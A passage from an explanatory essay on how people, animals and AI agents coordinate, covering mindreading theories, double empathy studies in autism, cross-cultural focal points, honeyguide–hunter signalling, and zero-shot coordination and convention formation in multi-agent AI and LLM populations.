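In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) draw a different lesson from the holism problem. They argue that good mindreading can't just be a matter of identifying people's mental states accurately, because there is never enough evidence to do that. In their example, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Nearly everyone over the age of four or five says he will look in the blue cupboard. But nothing in the story rules out that Maxi knows his mother likes to keep food in the green one. People ignore this possibility because they all fill in the story with the same assumptions.

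People's irrationality also makes them harder to interpret. Suppose Maxi chooses chocolate over crisps, crisps over fruit and fruit over chocolate. No consistent ranking fits all three choices, so an interpreter who wants to know what he really prefers has to treat at least one as a mistake. She could pick any of them. Apperly and colleagues think that which one she picks will depend partly on her culture, because it is useful to agree with the people around her about what Maxi wants.

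They conclude that a person is good at mindreading if she attributes thoughts that others, including the person she is interpreting, would accept as plausible and appropriate. She does this in three steps.

1. She rules out whole classes of thoughts. Anna Karenina can't be worrying about her smartphone.
2. A few plausible thoughts come to mind. Years of conversation have given her and the people around her similar ideas of what is plausible.
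3. She selects the most appropriate, taking account of the situation and of what others would find reasonable.

Apperly and colleagues compare this to buying a present. Bruno, a secretary, has to choose the whole office's gift for the 50th birthday of Tulip, the head of department. He is sure she would most enjoy a wine-tasting class, but he buys her opera tickets because drawing attention to her liking for alcohol might be awkward in front of colleagues who don't drink. Bruno is coordinating with the office as well as with Tulip. He can do this alone at his desk because earlier dealings with them have taught him what they would think. This is why Apperly and colleagues call mindreading "asynchronous" coordination.

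They cite experiments in which people's interpretations depended on context and age. In one, young adults looked at a picture of a social scene and said what a man in it was thinking or feeling. With no further information, 60 per cent said he was focused on what the woman was saying, and 20 per cent said he was worried about news he had to give her. When the researchers added that he had invited his daughter out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80 per cent said he was worried about the news. Older adults were more likely than younger ones to see him as angry. Each condition had only 20 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

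Lee and colleagues (2025) asked young adults from varied backgrounds to write stories about social situations that had mattered to them, and let the writers decide which interpretations were correct. They then tested 2,612 adolescents and adults on nine items based on these stories. People did better on stories by writers who resembled them in background and in traits associated with conditions such as autism, but this resemblance made the least difference to the best mindreaders.

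So similarity seems to help people understand each other, and skill seems to make them less dependent on it. The study doesn't show what produces that skill, though it may come from having known many different kinds of people, as Apperly and colleagues would expect. All the participants belonged to the same culture, so the study also leaves open how well even the best mindreaders could understand much less familiar minds.

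Apperly and colleagues contrast their view with simulation theories by saying, "We need not be similar, only coordinated." A mindreader has to know what Tulip and her colleagues would accept as a reasonable account of Tulip's feelings, but she doesn't need to have the same feelings herself.

Agreement is an odd standard for predicting what someone will do, because a whole office can agree that Bill will return a borrowed ladder and Bill may still keep it. Apperly and colleagues admit that the best assumptions for prediction may not be the best for other purposes, such as assigning blame. But like Zawidzki, they also think that people hold themselves to the interpretations others would give of them. If Bill knows that his colleagues consider him reliable and wants to keep deserving that trust, their shared opinion makes him more likely to return the ladder. Mindreading and mindshaping then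 support each other, and it becomes hard to say which came first.

### The cost of being surprised

Bill might return the ladder to protect his reputation, but people also do what others expect when they have nothing to gain. They suppress a cough in a quiet hallway, or wait until the end of a lecture to go to the toilet. In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) try to explain the feeling of obligation behind such behaviour. They distinguish it from moral obligation, which can require a person to tell a painful truth that nobody expects or wants to hear.

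Their explanation begins with the energy that brains use. The brain accounts for about 5 per cent of a rat's energy use, 9 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 20 per cent of a human being's. According to Theriault and colleagues, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses energy to process any difference between the prediction and the input. Unpredictable surroundings therefore take more energy to live in. Our surroundings consist largely of other people, whose behaviour depends on what we do.

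They set out the argument with two people, Amelia and Bob. In slightly simplified symbols, it goes as follows.

1. Amelia's prediction error is the difference between what Bob does, b(Bob), and what she predicted he would do, p(Amelia). So her error is |b(Bob) − p(Amelia)|.
2. Bob's error is likewise |b(Amelia) − p(Bob)|, the difference between what Amelia does and what he predicted.
3. The larger Bob's error, the more he may change his view of Amelia, and the more his behaviour may change with it.
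4. If Amelia can't foresee how his behaviour will change, her own error grows. She can therefore keep her error down by keeping |b(Amelia) − p(Bob)| small, which means doing what Bob expects.

Theriault and colleagues suggest treating behaviour as a list of features that are either present (1) or absent (0). Suppose Bob expects Amelia to say good morning, sit by the window and stay until five, so his prediction is (1, 1, 1). One day she arrives without a word, sits by the window and leaves at three. Her behaviour is (0, 1, 0), so his prediction is wrong about two features. The next day Bob might ask her what is wrong, avoid her or complain to the manager, and she can't tell which. If she had behaved as usual, she could have expected him to behave as usual too.

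Nobody has to punish Amelia for this. Theriault and colleagues cite evidence that prediction errors go along with bodily arousal, such as changes in sweating, pupil size and heart activity. Arousal can be pleasant, as when a surprising joke is funny. But they think the arousal caused by an unsettled social world often feels bad, and that people learn to feel uneasy before they disappoint someone. They expect nearly everyone to develop this unease through ordinary learning and memory, and through living among people who react to them, rather than to be born with it.

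The model would explain why people follow arbitrary customs without any threat of punishment. It also fits the steadier timing of Vesper's pairs and the turmoil in the homes of Garfinkel's students, whose relatives became baffled and angry. However, neither is strong evidence for it. Vesper's participants were trying to coordinate because she had asked them to, and a family might be angry with a son who behaves like a lodger because they feel insulted. To test the claim about energy, researchers would have to measure how much energy people use when others surprise them.

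Theriault and colleagues present the model as a simplified sketch and say that the exact relation between prediction error and energy use is unknown. They also list reasons why people don't always conform. Amelia may learn something valuable by provoking Bob with a pointed question. If she always gives in to him, she will become a doormat. Sometimes she may know him well enough to foresee how he will react if she surprises him.

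The third and fourth steps are the weakest part of the argument. Surprising someone can make him easier to predict. If Amelia has always lent Bob money and one day refuses, he may be surprised, but he will probably stop asking. Conforming can also work against a person when interests conflict. In matching pennies, a player who does what her opponent expects will lose every time. Theriault and colleagues can reply that other motives then outweigh the wish for a predictable life. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test.

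Even if the model is right, it explains order better than it explains cooperation, because the sense of should strengthens whatever pattern people already expect, whether or not it is good for them. Theriault and colleagues note that people may expect us to hurt others as well as to help them. Suppose Rose expects Bill to keep his cap when they could exchange. If Bill dislikes disappointing expectations, he has one more reason to keep it.

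In *The epistemic value of conformity*, a published comment on the model, Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021) discuss how the wish to be predictable helps create spontaneous order, but they also consider this motive intrinsically fragile. They describe it as epistemic, meaning that it concerns what a person can know or predict, and link it to the "broken windows" effect, in which visible signs of disorder encourage more disorder. Amelia, for example, might carry her rubbish home from a clean park because everyone expects her to. If she finds the park covered in litter, she may conclude that nobody expects this any more. Dropping her rubbish would then surprise no one, so the wish to be predictable would give her no reason to carry it home.

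## What happens when people or animals with unlike minds must coordinate?

If people coordinate partly by becoming alike, those whose minds differ should have more trouble coordinating. We can check this by looking at cases where minds already differ. Autistic and non-autistic people deal with each other every day, strangers from different countries sometimes have to guess what each other will do, and honey-hunters in parts of Africa work with a wild bird.

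### Misunderstanding in both directions

Clinicians define autism partly by lifelong difficulties in social communication. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, thinks conversations between autistic and non-autistic people go wrong because each person lacks insight into the other. In *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012), he calls this the "double empathy problem". In his view, it can arise between any two people with different outlooks, and the misunderstanding gets worse as the gap between them widens. The usual explanation attributes the problem only to the autistic person, who is said to be bad at working out what others think and feel.

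Suppose Ann asks a colleague what he thinks of her report, and he says the second half is wrong, assuming she will be glad to know. She expected some praise first, so she is offended and says "Interesting", which he takes literally. Each has misread the other, but if he is autistic and she isn't, people will probably say he lacks social skills.

Milton accepts that autistic people often lack insight into how non-autistic people see things, but argues that the reverse is equally true. In his account, non-autistic people seldom meet this kind of misunderstanding, so it shocks them, and they can restore their sense of normality by blaming the other person. Autistic people meet it constantly. They also have to understand the majority to get by, whereas most non-autistic people can ignore how autistic people think unless they have an autistic friend or relative. Milton therefore suspects that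 many autistic people understand the majority better than the majority understands them.

Some evidence suggests that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, cite studies in which non-autistic people struggled to identify autistic people's facial expressions and mental states. They also cite experiments in which autistic and non-autistic observers each predicted the movements of people in their own group more accurately than those of people in the other group.

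The two groups also seem to use some signals differently. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, non-autistic pairs get on better when they look at each other more and make more small listening noises, such as "mm", while autistic pairs get on better when they do less of both. An autistic listener who looks away in silence may therefore be comfortable but seem bored to a non-autistic speaker.

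Being alike doesn't always help, though. *Do you feel me?* describes a study in which non-autistic people were worse at recognizing emotions in photographs of autistic faces than in those of non-autistic faces. Autistic people were just as poor at recognizing the autistic expressions.

### Passing on a story

In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested Milton's idea with a version of the game Telephone. They put 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were entirely autistic, three were entirely non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. A researcher read the first person in each chain a story with 30 details about a bear's surreal adventure. That person told it to the second, who told it to the third, and so on.

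On average, people passed on 13.0 details in the autistic chains, 12.4 in the non-autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed ones. The result suggested that the mixed chains did worst because of the mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people. If autistic people were simply poor communicators, the autistic chains should have done worst.

But three chains of each type are a very small sample, because the people in a chain depend on one another. If the first person leaves out a detail, the other seven never hear it. The first people in the mixed chains passed on fewer details than those in the other chains. Crompton and colleagues say that the mixed chains then lost details faster, but the regression they report implies the opposite. Their fitted line puts the mixed chains about 5.5 details behind the non-autistic chains at the first telling and only about 1.5 behind at the eighth.

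Every mixed chain began with a non-autistic person, so much of the gap could have come from just three people. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these three may have been anxious or may have simplified the story for an autistic listener. When they scored each person relative to the first person in the chain, the mixed chains still did worse, at 52 per cent compared with 59 for the non-autistic chains and 64 for the autistic ones.

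The larger study published in 2025 involved 311 people, 154 of them autistic, in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. They worked in chains of up to six and passed on both a fictional story and a factual passage. This time half the mixed chains began with an autistic person.

The first study's main result did not replicate, as mixed chains passed on about as much information as the others. The data favoured a model that left out the type of chain over one that included it, by about 8 to 1 for the fictional story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage. Autistic and non-autistic chains again did about equally well overall, although autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster.

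The rapport ratings didn't fit the theory neatly either. On a 500-point scale, people telling the story in non-autistic chains rated rapport about 35 points higher than tellers in autistic or mixed chains did. So autistic tellers, on the whole, reported no more rapport in all-autistic chains than tellers did in mixed ones. Ratings were slightly higher when people knew which of the others were autistic, but the difference was statistically clear only for listeners.

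Crompton and colleagues think the greater variety of people in the second study may have obscured the effect of autism. Some autistic participants may also have worked hard to hide their differences, which can help a conversation but may harm their mental health over time. Retelling a story is much simpler than most conversations. The first result may also have been mainly due to how the mixed chains started.

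*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) found no penalty for mixed chains in a different task, where each person showed the next how to twist a 24-piece puzzle into the shape of a dog. The 310 participants seem to have been the same people, so this isn't independent confirmation. The team also ran group problem-solving tasks, which would be better evidence about joint work, but Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre's *Diversity in Social Intelligence Replication Project* describes the analyses as ongoing.

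In these tasks, autistic and non-autistic people coordinated successfully, with no measurable extra difficulty. The misunderstandings Milton describes may still be real, because a person can accurately repeat a story about a bear while badly misjudging what the storyteller thinks of them.

### A mismatch between partners

Critics say researchers use the term "double empathy" for too many things. Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, call the idea poorly conceptualized and say researchers confuse it with several others. An article on their analysis in The Conversation adds that the theory neglects other differences that affect empathy, such as gender. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that autism research urgently needs the idea as an alternative to the field's fallacies and injustices. Milton agreed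 in a lecture that the idea needs refining, but said it came from sociological theory, not psychological science (*Double Empathy On Stage*, Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026).

The critics reasonably distinguish between liking someone, feeling what she feels, predicting what she will do and passing on what she said. In the 2025 study, chains differed in rapport but not in accuracy, which would be puzzling if these were all the same thing.

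In 2017, Dimitris Bolis and colleagues proposed a more specific account, the dialectical misattunement hypothesis. They attribute the difficulty to a mismatch that develops between partners over time. People learn to predict others by interacting with them. Someone with an unusual style has fewer smooth interactions, so he and others get less practice at predicting each other, and a small initial difference can grow.

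On this view, the difference between two partners matters more than how autistic either of them is. If two friends both score 30 on a scale of autistic traits and another two score 10 and 30, the hypothesis predicts that the first pair will get on better, even though they have more autistic traits between them. Bolis and colleagues later found that similarity in autistic traits is associated with better friendships in the general population, a finding that *Do you feel me?* includes in its survey of evidence on double empathy. But people choose their friends, so the finding doesn't show how well mismatched people get on when they can't choose their partners.

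People in conversation can keep mismatches from growing by prompting each other to clarify or rephrase. *Beyond Single-Mindedness* (Dingemanse, Liesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) notes that they do this every few turns, and cites modelling which suggests that it greatly reduces how much reasoning each person has to do. Asking "Which one?" may be quicker than working out everything a speaker could have meant. But people ask only when they notice a problem. If Ann wrongly thinks her colleague was being rude, she won't ask what he meant, because she believes she understood him.

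### Naming a city for a stranger

When people have to coordinate without talking, they need to find a focal point, but what stands out to one group may not stand out to another. In *Mindshaping, Coordination, and Intuitive Alignment*, Pérez-Zapata and Apperly summarize nine studies in which a total of 1,148 people tried to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't communicate with.

Different groups often settled on different answers. When asked what they would find in a garden, adults most often chose a tree, while six- and seven-year-olds most often chose a bird. But people also had some idea of how others would answer. In one study, participants from Britain and from 30 other countries predicted each other's answers better than the overlap between the groups could explain.

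Another study asked 200 people from Chile and South Africa to name a city. Some tried to match the answer of someone from their own country, and others the answer of someone from anywhere in the world.

| Answer | Chileans matching a Chilean | South Africans matching a South African | Chileans matching anyone | South Africans matching anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago | 94% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
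| Cape Town | 0% | 42% | 0% | 1% |
| Johannesburg | 0% | 37% | 0% | 6% |
| New York | 0% | 0% | 52% | 64% |

By these figures, two randomly chosen Chileans thinking of a Chilean partner would both say Santiago about 88 per cent of the time (0.94 × 0.94). Two South Africans thinking of a South African partner would match on Cape Town or Johannesburg about 31 per cent of the time. A Chilean and a South African would almost never match if both gave their home answers. If both thought of a partner from anywhere, they would both say New York about 33 per cent of the time (0.52 × 0.64).

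People therefore made up for most of the failure by changing their answers, but some lost more than others. Chileans were nearly certain to match each other but had only a one-in-three chance of matching a foreign partner, while South Africans did about as well with a Chilean as with each other. This is only one question, but on 14 of the 15 questions people gave answers for a foreign partner that they hadn't given for a compatriot.

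Pérez-Zapata and Apperly think that people learn what will seem obvious to others by dealing with similar people, and predict that someone who has dealt with more kinds of people will adjust better. New York worked as a meeting point for their participants because people in both countries had heard of it and knew that foreigners had too. To coordinate with a partner who had never heard of New York, they would need something else in common.

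### Watching the same films

What people notice may also affect whom they befriend. To study this, researchers show people the same films in a brain scanner, record how activity in each region rises and falls, and calculate how closely two viewers' patterns match. A close match suggests the viewers process the film similarly, though it doesn't reveal what either is thinking.

In 2018, the psychologist Carolyn Parkinson and colleagues mapped the friendships among 279 graduate students and scanned the brains of 42 of them. Friends responded more alike than friends of friends, and similarity fell further with distance in the network. In 2023, Elisa Baek and colleagues scanned 66 first-year university students and found that lonely students responded in idiosyncratic ways, even after allowing for how socially isolated they were.

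The 2018 study couldn't show whether people befriend those who see things as they do or come to see things alike because they are friends. In 2025, Yixuan Lisa Shen and colleagues reported scans of 41 students taken before they met. Students who responded more alike were more likely to be friends eight months later, and friendship can't have caused the similarity because they were still strangers when they were scanned.

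Something else, such as having similar families, could lead two people to respond alike to a film and also join the same clubs. Researchers can allow for age or nationality, but not for everything in a person's past. Cause and effect are also hard to separate for loneliness, since being lonely might change what people pay attention to in a film.

None of these studies measured whether people with similar responses predict each other more accurately or work together better. They suggest that people with unlike minds are less likely to seek each other's company. That matters for friendship, but less for traffic, because drivers can't choose whom they meet on the road.

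### A bird that leads people to honey

The greater honeyguide, a small African bird, eats beeswax. It knows where wild bees nest, and people have the smoke and axes to open the nests. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* describes how they work together. A honey-hunter calls, whistles or bangs on trees. A honeyguide approaches, answers with a chattering call and flies towards a nest. The hunter follows, subdues the bees and takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax left behind.

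Yao honey-hunters in Mozambique attract honeyguides with a trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, compared this call with other human and animal sounds of similar loudness. The call raised the chance that a honeyguide would guide the hunters from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the chance that they would be led to a nest from 17 to 54 per cent. These figures imply that about half of the guided searches succeeded with the other sounds and about four fifths with the call. The birds were evidently responding to more than the noise of people nearby.

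Hadza honey-hunters in Tanzania whistle instead. For *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), Spottiswoode and Wood played the same recordings to birds in Tanzania and Mozambique. According to BirdGuides, honeyguides in Tanzania were over three times as likely to cooperate on hearing the Hadza call as the Yao one, and those in Mozambique were almost twice as likely to cooperate on hearing the Yao call.

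The guiding behavior evolved, but according to the University of Cambridge, the birds adapt it to local calls by learning. Each side then rewards the other for keeping to the custom. A hunter who uses the local call finds more honey, and a bird that responds to it gets more wax. A stranger who used the wrong call would attract fewer birds.

The call is a convention in the sense that another sound would have worked as well, at least for the birds, though the hunters may have practical reasons to prefer certain sounds. The call wouldn't satisfy Lewis's definition, since nobody supposes that honeyguides share common knowledge with people. It fits Millikan's account much better, because each side can do its part by following precedent.

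Hunters can cooperate with honeyguides even if they misunderstand the birds' motives. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) collects accounts from 14 honey-hunting cultures of honeyguides leading people to other animals, sometimes lions or venomous snakes. This does sometimes happen, but the birds are probably not punishing people for failing to leave them wax. Hunters who believe they are have a reason to leave some, so the mistake may help the partnership.

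Honeyguides and honey-hunters have overlapping but not identical interests. In 2014, Brian Wood and colleagues reported that Hadza hunters often hid, buried or burned the honeycomb to keep the birds hungry, so that they would guide them again. People's reasons for taking part also vary. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025), Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers and found that honey-hunting there is mainly a pastime for boys herding cattle.

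### Which differences matter?

A honeyguide and a hunter differ far more in their senses, concepts and way of life than any two people do, but few of these differences affect the search for honey. They can find it together without the bird knowing why people like honey or the hunter knowing what wax tastes like to a bird.

Differences in signalling matter most when nobody notices the errors. A hunter who gives the wrong call can try another within minutes, but Ann may believe for years that her colleague is rude. Differences in salience are harder to correct by trial and error when people get only one guess, as they did when naming a city. They then need to know something about the other group, or at least about what both groups know.

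Better understanding doesn't remove a conflict of interests. The Hadza hunters who burned the honeycomb understood that a hungry honeyguide would guide them again, so they left it less to eat.

The partnership between bird and hunter is also very narrow. A hunter can't use the call to ask the bird to wait until tomorrow or to agree on a new division of the nest. People who live together have to settle questions like these constantly, and a signal that works for one familiar task won't be enough.

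## Do artificial agents form conventions that outsiders can join?

Artificial agents that learn by practising together develop local customs, as honeyguides and the hunters who call them do. Developers often train agents for a joint task by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself and keeps whatever raises their shared score. This process doesn't reward agents for behaving in ways that outsiders could follow. If many codes would work equally well, chance events early in training determine which one the copies settle on, so a team trained separately will probably settle on a different one.

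In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints about colour and number. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes how agents trained together can learn to use the hint "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. This works perfectly between copies of the same agent, but a newcomer will think the hint is about blue cards.

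Driving on the right is an arbitrary convention, but a visitor can learn it by watching the traffic. An agent that has to work with a new partner straight away can't first learn the partner's conventions by watching. Researchers call success in this situation zero-shot coordination.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the problem with a game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The nine have no labels, so the players have no common way to pick one out.

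Two copies trained together learn to pull the same 1-point lever and earn 1 every time. But if two teams have settled on different 1-point levers, an agent from one team and an agent from the other will earn nothing when paired. Separately trained agents match about one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever, which is the only one that strangers can single out. Pulling it would still be the better plan if it paid only 0.2. Self-play never leads to the odd lever, because copies trained together can earn more by settling on a 1-point lever.

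Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, shuffles the interchangeable levers separately for each partner during training. An agent that always pulls its fourth lever then meets partners whose fourth lever could be any of the nine, so pulling a 1-point lever scores only 1/9 on average. The shuffling never moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has the same reward, so the agents learn to pull it. Let J(A, B) be the average score when one player follows policy A and the other follows policy B. Self-play maximizes J(A, B), while other-play maximizes the average of J(A, φ(B)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. Over 30 training runs, other-play agents scored 0.9 with both copies and strangers, while self-play agents scored 1 with copies but failed with strangers.

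The odd lever is a kind of focal point that the agents can find from the payoffs alone, without the shared culture that the Chileans and South Africans needed when they both named New York. The agents still need to reason the same way, because Hu and colleagues' argument that other-play is the best method assumes that the partner uses it too. Two people looking at a row of levers might both pull the leftmost one and earn 1, but an other-play agent would earn nothing with either of them. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls the original proof informal and restates the problem as finding the best algorithm to recommend to every player when the players share no labels.

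### Strangers at the card table

Hu and colleagues also tested their method on Hanabi, where the highest possible score is 25. They shuffled the colours because these are interchangeable. In some versions, they trained agents to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and random starting point, and then paired them up.

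| Training method | Average score with a copy | Average score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with shuffled colours | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

An agent's score with its copies barely predicts how it will do with a stranger. Card prediction alone helped more than shuffling alone. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages agents to act on what the hints literally reveal about the cards, which any partner can also work out.

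Agents trained with shuffled colours can still develop codes that treat every colour alike. One such agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the best bot trained with both additions and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. On the same decks, the first bot scored higher in 15 games, tied in 2 and scored lower in 3. The test was small, but the self-play bot's average with people was less than half the 20.99 it had averaged with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. An agent can therefore play well with unfamiliar partners trained the same way and still play poorly with others.

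Hu and colleagues had also tried to imitate the ladder of expectations by training an agent at each level to respond as well as possible to the level below it, starting from a player who acts at random. Their agents failed when paired with strangers. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time. Their method also doesn't require finding a game's interchangeable parts first, which can be very hard.

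Self-play had similar problems in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents worked well with copies of themselves but much less well with people. Agents trained with a model of human play worked better with people.

In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues reported that agents could learn to work with people by practising with a single partner across a huge number of computer-generated kitchens. A private code that depends on one kitchen's layout is of little use when the layout keeps changing. The same year, Tin Dizdarević and colleagues introduced the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which releases about 3,000 human games of Hanabi and tests agents with bots trained to play like people. The test is easy to repeat, but a high score would show only that an agent can work with bots that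 imitate people.

Practising with more partners can also help. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) points out that a speaker trained with a single listener may develop word meanings that suit only that listener. But agents that understand many partners needn't all speak alike. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), trained agents communicated about pictures of faces with a success rate of 98.6 per cent, but scored only 68.4 per cent on a measure of how far they shared conventions. A little imitation during training raised that score to 82.7 per cent and barely affected success. A lot of imitation raised it to 87.3 per cent but cut success to 89.3 per cent. These agents had all practised together extensively, yet they understood one another best when they communicated least alike. A newcomer to such a group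 would have to learn several dialects.

### A naming game for language models

Language models might seem easier partners because they all learn from large amounts of human writing. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested them in a naming game like the one Centola and Baronchelli had used with people. Each group usually consisted of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two random copies each chose one of ten letters, earning 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw its last five rounds but had no information about the group. The instructions described a game with a single partner, so the copies weren't told that their partners changed.

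All four models reached group-wide conventions, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet. Like Barr's simpler agents, these were rewarded only for matching their current partner, not for agreeing with the group as a whole.

The groups' choice of letter was less random than it looked. When the only options were Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 with an empty memory showed no clear preference, choosing M 5,079 times out of 10,000. But groups of these copies settled on M in all 40 runs.

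The bias appears when agents respond to failure. After failing twice, first by playing M against Q and then Q against M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M about 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an impartial agent would choose Q just as often, but Llama 3.1 agents chose it only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this produce more successes with M, which lead agents to choose M more often.

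Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it doesn't appear in an agent's first choice. That is a useful warning against testing agents only in isolation. But the bias is still in how each agent responds to its history, so a researcher could find it by testing a single agent with enough different histories.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, whatever happened. They counted how many it took to convert the rest.

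| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that all began by using Q switched to M without any pressure. The thresholds for Claude are close to the 25 per cent found in an experiment with people, but those for the other models vary so much that there seems to be no general threshold for language models. The comparison between models is also rough, since the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and Ashery and colleagues ran fewer trials with them.

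A group with a weak convention may adapt to an outsider that keeps to its own choice. One newcomer was enough to switch 47 copies of Llama 3 from Q to M.

Agreement isn't guaranteed, either. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), a larger simulation based on the responses of four models, uses the term "mixed-state pairs" for pairs of words on which a group hasn't agreed after 100,000 rounds.

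### Mixing the models

Ashery and colleagues left groups that mix different models to future work, and later studies have often kept models separate too. *Indirect tipping* (2026), for example, uses models from four developers but puts each in its own group. Without mixed groups, it is hard to tell whether the agents agree because they are copies of the same model.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed models of different sizes. A typical group had eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model from one family, such as Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had received, and initially contained only its own model's label, a meaningless string such as "fmhja". At each step, one agent output a label and another added it to its memory, dropping the oldest. The instructions didn't mention a reward or a goal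 of agreeing.

The groups began in complete disagreement. In all seven model families tested, they settled most often on the most capable model's label, next most often on the medium model's and least often on the small model's. With only two models and two labels, they settled on the larger model's label 67 per cent of the time for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81 per cent for Claude 5 and 83 per cent for Qwen 3.5.

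Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly each model favours the majority in its memory. Suppose 12 of an agent's 20 remembered labels are "fmhja". An agent with no such tendency will say "fmhja" 60 per cent of the time, and one with a strong tendency will say it more often. They call this tendency assertion strength, w. If x_k is the share of the group's speech that goes to label k, and w_k is the strength of the model that brought the label, they describe its growth as

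dx_k/dτ = x_k · (w_k · x_k − Σₗ wₗ · xₗ²)

where one unit of τ is the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. They estimated strengths of 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52 for the three Gemma 4 models. If each label starts with a third of the speech, the average term is (3.44 + 3.19 + 2.52)/9, or about 1.02. The large model's label then grows at a rate of (3.44/3 − 1.02)/3, or about 4 percentage points per unit of time. The medium model's label grows by less than 2 points, and the small model's shrinks by about 6. The lead feeds on itself, because a label that people hear more often makes up more of every memory. In the experiments, the large model's label won 78 per cent of the time.

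The equation only roughly predicts each round's changes, with a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual movements. Minegishi and colleagues estimated the strengths from the same runs, so the equation is more useful as a description of what happened than as an independent test of why it happened.

They also mixed three models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B's label won 39 per cent of the time, Qwen 2.5 32B's won 36 per cent and Qwen 3.5 27B's won 25 per cent, all fairly close to the third expected by chance. So different models could agree on a label without one clearly dominating.

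This is the most direct evidence here that artificial agents needn't be copies to share a convention. The test was an easy one, though. Two of the three models in the last experiment came from the same developer. All the agents saw the same list of meaningless labels, so it hardly mattered if the models had different concepts or noticed different things. Agents also had no reason to insist on their own label.

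Being copies of the same model doesn't guarantee agreement either. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, put four copies of a model in a simulated Korean online community and had them discuss something that needed a name, without telling them to invent one. After 12 episodes, the researchers asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged, and counted a success if at least two gave the same one. Groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo never succeeded, groups of GPT-4o did so 20 per cent of the time, and groups of GPT-5.6 Sol always did. The copies were equally similar to each other in every group, so the difference must come from the models' abilities.

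### What a pointless rule can teach

An agent loses nothing by adopting someone else's label. Getting agents to follow a rule against something they would otherwise do is harder, because others have to enforce it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies how agents learn to obey and enforce such rules.

Their agents moved around a grid, eight at a time, eating berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. About 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point from each berry. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

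In some groups, eating the poisonous berry also marked the agent as a rule-breaker by changing how it looked to the others, though not to itself. Any agent could fire a beam at another, which made the agent that fired lose 20 points and the target lose 35. If the target was marked, the agent that fired also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A third set of groups had the same rule plus a pointless one, which marked agents for eating harmless berries of a second colour.

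Agents with no rules never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with the useful rule first got better at punishing marked agents, then learned to avoid the poisonous berry because eating it got them punished. Groups that also had the pointless rule spent less time poisoned throughout. They also kept punishing accurately once they had learned to, while some groups with only the useful rule went back to punishing innocent agents.

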